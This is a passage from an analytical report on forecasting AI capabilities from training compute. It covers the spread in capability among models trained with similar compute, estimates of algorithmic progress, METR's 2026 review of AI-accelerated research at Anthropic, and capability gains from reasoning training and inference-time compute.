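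Finally, part of the spread comes from errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, a French model, starts from a press report that the company spent less than €20 million on training, then assumes a price per chip-hour and a utilisation rate. For the Chinese model GLM-4, Epoch AI had to guess the number of parameters, so it labels the estimate only "likely". That label allows for an error of a factor of ten, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, about as large as the spread being measured.

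Scores are also uncertain. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 4 ECI points apart, although they presumably came from the same pre-training run.

### The spread as an amount of compute

To compare the variation on different tests, one can convert it into compute:

spread in orders of magnitude = residual standard deviation ÷ slope per tenfold increase in compute

The residual standard deviation is the typical distance between a model's score and the fitted line. If models typically lie 6 points from a line that rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the spread is equivalent to 0.5 orders of magnitude of compute. A model one standard deviation above the line performs like a typical model with about three times its compute.

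The next table applies this to straight lines fitted to the models in Epoch AI's tables. The ECI rows use the 13 models with both an ECI score and a compute figure in those tables.

| Sample | Slope per tenfold increase | Residual standard deviation | Spread (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 20 models | 10.8 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, 14 models of at least 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
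| MATH Level 5, 12 models | 10.5 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| ECI, 13 models | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| ECI, same 13 models, adjusted for release date | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The best single estimate of the spread in general ability among models trained with similar compute is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Accounting for release date as well reduces it to 0.5, or a factor of three. The spread is larger on individual tests, which dangerous capabilities resemble more closely than they resemble general ability.

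These values are very rough. With 13 models, the 95 per cent interval for the unadjusted ECI slope runs from 1.3 to 8.5, so the spread could be from 0.4 to almost 3. The true value is more likely to be near the lower end, because errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line, which makes the spread look larger. Using steeper slopes from larger samples, Denain's figures give a spread of 0.6 on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MATH Level 5, and the average slope from the Llama families gives 0.5 on the ECI. Errors in the scores also add to the apparent spread. For most of these models, the margin of error on the ECI score alone corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points or more, nearly as much as the 2.3 points left after adjusting for date.

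The spread determines how well compute can rank two models. Suppose that deviations from the line follow a normal distribution and are unrelated between developers. The chance that the model with more compute is also the more capable one would then be:

| Ratio of compute | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 0.7 | Spread of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 84% | 76% | 64% |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 69% |

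A model trained with twice the compute of another is only modestly more likely to be the more capable of the two, even in general ability. A tenfold difference in compute is a good predictor of which model has greater general ability, but a poor predictor of which is better at a skill that varies as much between models as mathematics did in 2024.

The correlations follow from the same quantities. If the logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude across a sample, and the spread is s, then:

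correlation = σ / √(σ² + s²)

With s at 0.7, models spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute would show a correlation of 0.90 between compute and capability. The correlation would fall to 0.20 if the models were spread evenly over half an order of magnitude, even though compute would have the same effect on capability in both samples.

### The leading developers

The first model to reach a dangerous capability will probably come from one of a few companies, which may be more alike than the developers in these samples. They can all afford extensive experiments, and they learn from one another's publications and former staff. A sample that includes Falcon and Yi may exaggerate how much these companies differ.

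Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or 5 ECI points. If capability rises with compute as it does within the Llama families, that range corresponds to only half an order of magnitude of compute. But the ten are close together partly because they were selected for being the most capable, and several came from the same company.

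Taking the best model from each developer avoids the second problem. As of 2 August 2026, the highest scores in Epoch AI's ECI table were 162.5 for Anthropic, 161.7 for OpenAI, 157.3 for Moonshot, 156.4 for Alibaba, 154.6 for Google, 154.4 for DeepSeek, 154.3 for Meta and 153.9 for xAI. The standard deviation of these eight scores is 3.4 points, which is close to the residual in the older sample and equivalent to about 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute at the Llama slope. This spread reflects differences in both compute and method. The part due to method must be smaller than 0.4 if the two are unrelated, but it could be larger if companies with less compute make up for it with better methods, because the differences would then partly cancel.

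Compute figures are available for only a few leading models, but two pairs suggest large differences in efficiency. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0 on the ECI, compared with 139.1 for Grok-3, and used about a third as much compute by Epoch AI's rough estimates. Two pairs cannot establish a typical spread, but they don't support the idea that methods at the frontier have become nearly identical. A reasonable working figure for the spread is about 0.5 orders of magnitude, though 0.3 and 0.8 are both plausible.

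Even a modest spread affects when a dangerous capability first arrives, because that date depends on the best model, not the typical one. If eight developers each trained a model with the same compute, and the spread was 0.5, the best of the eight would on average perform like a typical model trained with five times as much compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a forecast based on the typical model would be about a year too late. With a spread of 0.3, the best model's advantage would be equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute, and the forecast would be about eight months too late. A forecaster can correct for this error if the same company leads every time, but not if the lead comes from an unusually successful training run.

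The company that leads in general ability also may not be the first to cross a particular threshold. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their general scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A developer that concentrates on programming could therefore reach a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks with less compute, and a lower general score, than its rivals.

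## How fast does algorithmic progress lower the compute a capability needs?

Estimates of how much the compute needed for a capability falls each year range from about threefold to sixtyfold. The lowest is for predicting text equally well, and the highest is for later developers matching a result that someone else has already achieved. Forecasting when a model will first reach a dangerous capability requires a different rate, the speed at which methods improve at the frontier. There is evidence that this rate roughly doubled at Anthropic in 2026.

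### Comparing two dates

To measure the gain from better methods, a researcher picks a score and compares the compute that reached it at two dates. If reaching it took C₁ at first and C₂ after t years, then:

yearly gain = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

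Comparisons like this require training both the old kind of model and the new one, so researchers more often fit a formula to published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, fitted a scaling law with an added term for date to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It is usually summarized as finding that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. Over the whole period the fall was about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year if spread evenly over 11 years. The data end in 2023, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

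In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose nearly 10 points a year among models trained with similar compute, and about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A year of better methods therefore raised scores about as much as a sixfold increase in compute (0.8 orders of magnitude).

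The answer depends heavily on the second number. At the Llama families' slope of about 9 points, the same yearly improvement is equivalent to using nearly 12 times the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, so their data are compatible with anything from almost no progress to very fast progress.

### Why catching up is faster

The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 the team estimated that the compute needed to reproduce an earlier model's capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This decline is called catch-up progress.

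Individual pairs of models can suggest even higher rates. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls almost 400-fold a year, while comparing Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B implies a fall of about 16-fold a year. But people discuss these pairs because the differences are striking, so the pairs are a poor guide to the typical rate.

There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. The first developer to reach a score was usually trying to build the best model its budget allowed, not to reach that score with as little compute as possible, so the starting compute figure may be higher than the methods of the day required. Later developers know the score is achievable, can copy choices that worked, and can train on text written by stronger models. They may also tune their models to a familiar test,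 in which case their scores overstate how much of the original capability they have reproduced.

Part of the effect is statistical. A catch-up estimate tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a score, and the model that sets this record among many attempts is likely to be unusually efficient. If the compute developers needed had a spread of half an order of magnitude, the record could be about five times lower with eight developers trying than with one.

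Methods at the frontier seem to have improved less than 60-fold a year. The ECI scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 imply a rise of about 17 points a year between June 2024 and August 2025. If raw compute grew 4.5-fold a year and methods improved 60-fold, scores should have risen 22 to 29 points a year, depending on the slope used. A sixfold improvement in methods would give 13 to 17 points. This check is rough because the compute behind both models is uncertain, but it suggests that forecasters should not use the top catch-up rate to predict when a model will first reach a capability. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow.

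The difference becomes very large within two years. The table assumes a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. Its last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the training in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | H100 chips for a 30-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
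| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 380 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 27 |

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, only a well-funded company or a government could repeat the run after two years, but if it falls sixtyfold a year, a university department could. Any fixed legal limit in FLOP would become less effective at the same rate. The bottom row is uncertain because it requires a model trained with about as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 to match one trained with several thousand times more, and nobody knows whether catch-up can continue that far.

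### Do the gains depend on scale?

The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements, such as a different optimiser or a different way of marking the position of each token, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

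The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of model, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. Together, all the improvements that worked equally well at every scale gave less than a tenfold gain, far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. The second was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice.

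These two changes gave extrapolated gains of 352-fold and 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute. Together they made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain the researchers could account for.

A small calculation shows how such a gain can grow without any new invention. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.04 under an old method and as C^−0.05 under a new one, where C is compute in multiples of the amount at which the two perform equally well. To match the old method at C, the new one needs only C^0.8, so:

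efficiency gain = C / C^0.8 = C^0.2

The gain is 1.6-fold at C = 10 and 4-fold at C = 1,000. If developers increase compute 4.5-fold a year, the gain over the old method rises by 35 per cent a year even without further algorithmic improvements, while progress measured against the new method is zero. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that real estimates can show exponential progress or none, depending on the baseline method.

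*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered this possibility and found little sign of it. Versions of its formula that let the scaling law's exponents change over time fitted the data no better, and the estimated changes were tiny. However, compute and date rose together in its historical data, which makes it hard to tell methods that help more at larger scale from steady improvement over time. Gundlach and colleagues could separate the two by experiment, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. The experiments are good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating far beyond the models they tested.

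*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive, which seems too strong, and offers a simple formula for an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and A is the quality of the available methods. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing until T rises too, and once T reaches 100, capability is 10,000. Under this formula, a sudden improvement in methods would have no effect until developers had enough compute to use it. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were preparing for large runs. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that help small models.

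If gains depend on scale, the compute needed for a capability will fall more slowly for small developers than the table implies, and the largest companies will benefit most from new methods. This need not contradict MIRI's catch-up estimate. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but catch-up on benchmarks also reflects better training data and post-training, which their experiments did not cover.

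### METR's review of Anthropic

All these estimates assume a fairly steady rate of progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that the rate had changed at one leading company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

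METR's staff worked on the review at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned news summary, says their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. It also says METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

Few outsiders have had as much access to a leading developer as METR had to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints METR's list of what it could examine, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, and its training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics the two organisations had agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that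 it considered too sensitive.

In the main measurement, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on the interviews and private data, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

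Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Someone who followed only released models would have noticed the change later and judged it smaller.

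METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute growth could still have produced much of the progress if Anthropic kept increasing its training compute at the old rate, but something else must explain why progress became faster.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress sped up from a rate of 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the added 0.9. METR calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and a gain in one person's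 productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also looked for anything that might soon slow progress, such as a shortage of data, compute for experiments or new ideas. It found no significant obstacle for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review and was not confident in the result.

### How far to trust the 1.9

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, but not the evidence itself. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that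 Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions because he has seen the data, but he is not a neutral judge.

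METR cautions that the number may overstate recent progress or understate future progress. The index uses well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's concern that messier work may not have improved as quickly. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated that progress, and either would exaggerate the change. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

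The estimate also depends on the analysis used. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a doubling across the industry.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If so, AI assistance may explain much less of the acceleration, and there is less reason to expect the rate to keep increasing. This explanation fits the timing well and may also help explain why the figure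 for all developers is lower. But METR had seen private data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so the public scores alone are not enough to determine the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes AI's share of it. He uses a model that Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

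software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute is the compute that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to training the final model. If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles, whereas the extra labour alone would raise it by only 46 per cent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

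His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and it is partly a question of classification, since AI would still be the reason for buying the extra compute. It still matters for monitoring, because the acceleration would not show up in the FLOP of each training run but might show up in a company's total chip use.

### What a change of pace does to a forecast

Forecasts that extrapolate compute usually treat algorithmic progress as a fixed yearly multiplier. Suppose raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods make each unit of compute six times as effective, so effective compute grows 27-fold a year. If a capability needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best model, the wait is log(100) / log(27) = 1.4 years. The table gives the wait if progress then speeds up, assuming each one-point gain on the capability index always takes the same multiple of effective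 compute.

| Pace relative to the earlier trend | Months until the capability arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 |
| 1.4 (METR's figure with all developers' models) | 12 |
| 1.9 (METR's figure for Anthropic) | 9 |
| 2.8 (upper end of METR's interval) | 6 |

A forecaster who extrapolated only raw compute and ignored better methods would expect to wait 37 months. A forecaster who assumed methods would keep improving at the old rate would still predict a date eight months too late if progress became 1.9 times as fast. Tracking training compute would not have revealed the error, because compute growth had not sped up.

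Under the same assumptions, methods would have to improve more than 100-fold a year, up from sixfold, for effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale while raw compute still grows 4.5-fold a year. If methods had previously improved threefold a year, they would now have to improve about 31-fold. Anthropic's methods may have improved that much on easily graded tasks. But it is at least as likely that a point on the index no longer represents the same amount of compute as it did for older models. If so, converting recent progress into effective compute gives misleading figures.

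### Effective compute is known only afterwards

Researchers cannot directly observe A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that they usually calculate it as the increase in capability that growth in compute does not account for. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, from the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. If a model is more capable than its training compute suggested, researchers therefore attribute the difference to a higher A, which raises the model's effective compute to match its capability. This method guarantees a close fit between effective compute and capability, so the fit is not evidence of successful prediction.

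A developer can try to estimate A before a run by testing new methods on small models, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that such an estimate can be too high or too low. Multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain by a factor of 2.7, while a small test of the transformer would have understated its advantage in a large run. A developer with a new method cannot be sure which error will be larger.

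Companies can probably forecast better than outsiders because they have records of many earlier training runs. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but there is no public record of how accurate such forecasts have been. Outsiders' early forecasts of the pace of progress have been poor. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

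Even after a model is finished, it can be unclear whether it has crossed a capability threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this judgement almost four months after that date, with access to private data on the models.

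## How much capability is added after pre-training?

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gained about as much general ability after pre-training as it would have from 15 to 35 times as much pre-training compute. The gain probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. Users can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer. Neither adds to its training compute, so a model can cross a capability threshold without a new training run.

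### How a trained model improves

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. The model writes 16 answers to each question and earns a reward for each correct one. The method then compares each reward with the others in the group:

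advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the answers with a positive advantage. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from that question.

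Using more compute when a model runs also helps, whether the model writes a longer chain of reasoning or many separate answers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of this compute.

Tools such as a web browser let a model look up facts it would otherwise have to remember. Agent software calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and passes results from one step to the next. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Code software makes the underlying Claude model far better at programming. Building such software takes engineers' time but no training compute.

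### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. At its high reasoning setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. On MATH Level 5, it scored 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Both that figure and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o are best guesses.

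DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a clearer case because DeepSeek named the base model and published the method. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, without examples of human reasoning. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps. The current version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent with no further training.

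Estimates of the compute for this training differ widely. Epoch AI put it at a fifth of the pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75 per cent, or 100,000 hours of chip time. Counting operations gives a still lower figure, about 0.5 per cent of the operations in pre-training. The model wrote 5.3 million answers, at 512 per step. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, that makes 53 billion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. Chips usually run well below their peak speed while a model writes text, which may explain why the share of chip time was larger.

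Other leading developers soon released reasoning models. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model. GPT-4o scored 128.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1 scored 142.3, o3 scored 146.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. If the analysts are right, OpenAI's flagship models gained nearly 22 points in 15 months without a newly pre-trained base model.

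### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement after pre-training is easier to compare with a larger training run if both are in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the model that receives the improvement. C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

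One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20. Matching GPT-3 by pre-training alone would have required at least 19 times Toolformer's pre-training compute in addition to what it had already used, whereas the fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of that pre-training compute. On these tests, each operation of fine-tuning therefore achieved about as much as 19,000 operations of further pre-training.

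Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other methods:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software for programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
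| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these results from other researchers' papers and had low confidence in each individual figure. Most of these figures are minimums, because a paper might show only that an improved model beat some larger one. The figures also come from older models. Developers now build many of these methods into their models, so the methods can't be expected to produce the same gains again in a 2026 model.

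The same calculation gives a rough value for o1. Denain's trend lines rise 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5 for each tenfold increase in compute. o1's gains over GPT-4o are therefore equivalent to about 260 times the compute on GPQA and 440 times on MATH. Its gain of 14 ECI points is equivalent to only 15 to 35 times the compute, depending on whether a tenfold increase adds 12 points or 9. Post-training improved science and mathematics much more than general ability. A forecaster who applied the general figure to a skill that developers had trained intensively would predict too late a date for that skill.

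### Returns to reinforcement learning at scale

The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers had started from such a low level. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it added about 1 per cent to the training compute of the first reasoning models. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. That is a hundredfold rise relative to pre-training in the seven months after o1, though at a different company. It fits Epoch AI's estimate that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months.

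Ord doubts that the gains can continue at this level of compute. He compared two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. He concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's training curve for o3 was consistent with this, rising from 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude.

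Ord then compares this with pre-training, which grew about a hundredfold between successive generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier studies found that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much computation when the model is used. Doubling the orders of magnitude, from three to six, means that reinforcement learning must grow a millionfold to match one such generation.

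The next table gives the effect on the total bill, with pre-training held constant.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute if reinforcement learning grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute barely raised the cost of a training run, but once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, each further tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole run. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before scaling stopped being cheap.

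Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin because OpenAI had removed the compute values from the charts' horizontal axes and Ord had few data points. Better algorithms can also change how quickly performance improves with compute. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as the one DeepSeek had used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different methods also level off at different scores, so one company's curve is weak evidence about another's.

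Results from 2026 show that reinforcement learning keeps working when developers use much more of it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company built this programming model by scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model. Post-training took more compute than pre-training, and the scores were still rising. Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 was used after the original pre-training. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model would keep improving over many thousands of steps, in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

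These are companies' accounts of their own products, and Cursor measured the gains from Composer 1.5 mainly on an internal test. They are also compatible with Ord's analysis, because when capability rises with the logarithm of compute, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute. The dispute is about how large each gain is, and neither company published enough to settle it for the largest models. The best ECI score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 162.5 in August 2026, so overall progress did not stop when reinforcement learning began to require large amounts of compute.

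### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete shows a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

The timing supports only part of that explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, five months after the ECI trend changed. The best score had already risen in May, from 127.3 for April's GPT-4 Turbo to 128.3 for GPT-4o and then 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the error margins on these scores overlap. In the year before April 2024, the best score had risen only 1.5 points above GPT-4's. Reasoning training can't explain the first months of faster growth, but it probably sustained the pace afterward, since o1, o3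 and GPT-5 account for much of the later rise.

Someone tracking pre-training compute would not have expected capability to start improving faster, because neither Epoch AI nor Ord describes a matching speed-up in that compute. Epoch AI reports that it was still growing four- to fivefold a year, while Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that its growth had stalled.

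### Adding up different kinds of training

The usual FLOP total counts reinforcement learning and pre-training operations equally. If OpenAI had used 10 per cent more compute to pre-train GPT-4o, Denain's trend implies that its GPQA Diamond score would have risen by about half a point. Reasoning training that used no more than that extra amount of compute, combined with longer computation at inference, raised the score by 29 points.

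A forecaster cannot correct the total by giving post-training a single larger weight, because the right weight depends on how capability is measured. For o1, each operation of post-training would count for about 2,600 operations of pre-training on GPQA Diamond, but only 140 to 340 on the ECI. The weight also falls as developers do more reinforcement learning, because each further gain takes more compute. Part of o1's improvement did not come from training compute. Ord estimates that the ability to use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long contributed much more than the improvement at a fixed length.

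The usual totals of training compute leave out the separate reward models that developers may train to judge answers during reinforcement learning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers credited such models with much of their system's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The totals also leave out the compute used for a teacher model in distillation.

### Crossing a threshold without a new run

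Even a perfectly weighted total of training compute would describe a model only as it was when training ended. Suppose a threshold is a 50 per cent success rate on some dangerous task, and a new model scores 40 per cent. If its success rate rose with the computation used to answer as steeply as o1's did on AIME, about 30 points per tenfold increase, then 2.2 times the computation would take it over the threshold. The developer could therefore have tested the model correctly with less computation and reported that it was below the threshold.

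Letting a model compute for longer when it answers may not help with dangerous tasks the way it does with AIME. Some scores level off however long the model computes, and generating many answers helps only if someone can tell which one is right. It's usually easy to check whether an attack on a computer system works, but much harder to check a laboratory procedure without carrying it out.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Under the trade-off Ord uses between training and inference compute, that hundredfold saving in training would require about 1,000 times as much computation per task. Few people would use that much for everyday work, but a government might use it for one important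 attack.

The cost of reaching a given capability also falls, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, an attack that costs $1 million to produce today would cost $10,000 within two to three years. Newly trained models account for some of the fall, but faster chips and more efficient software also make existing models cheaper to run. If a threshold includes a spending limit, a model can therefore cross it just because prices fall.

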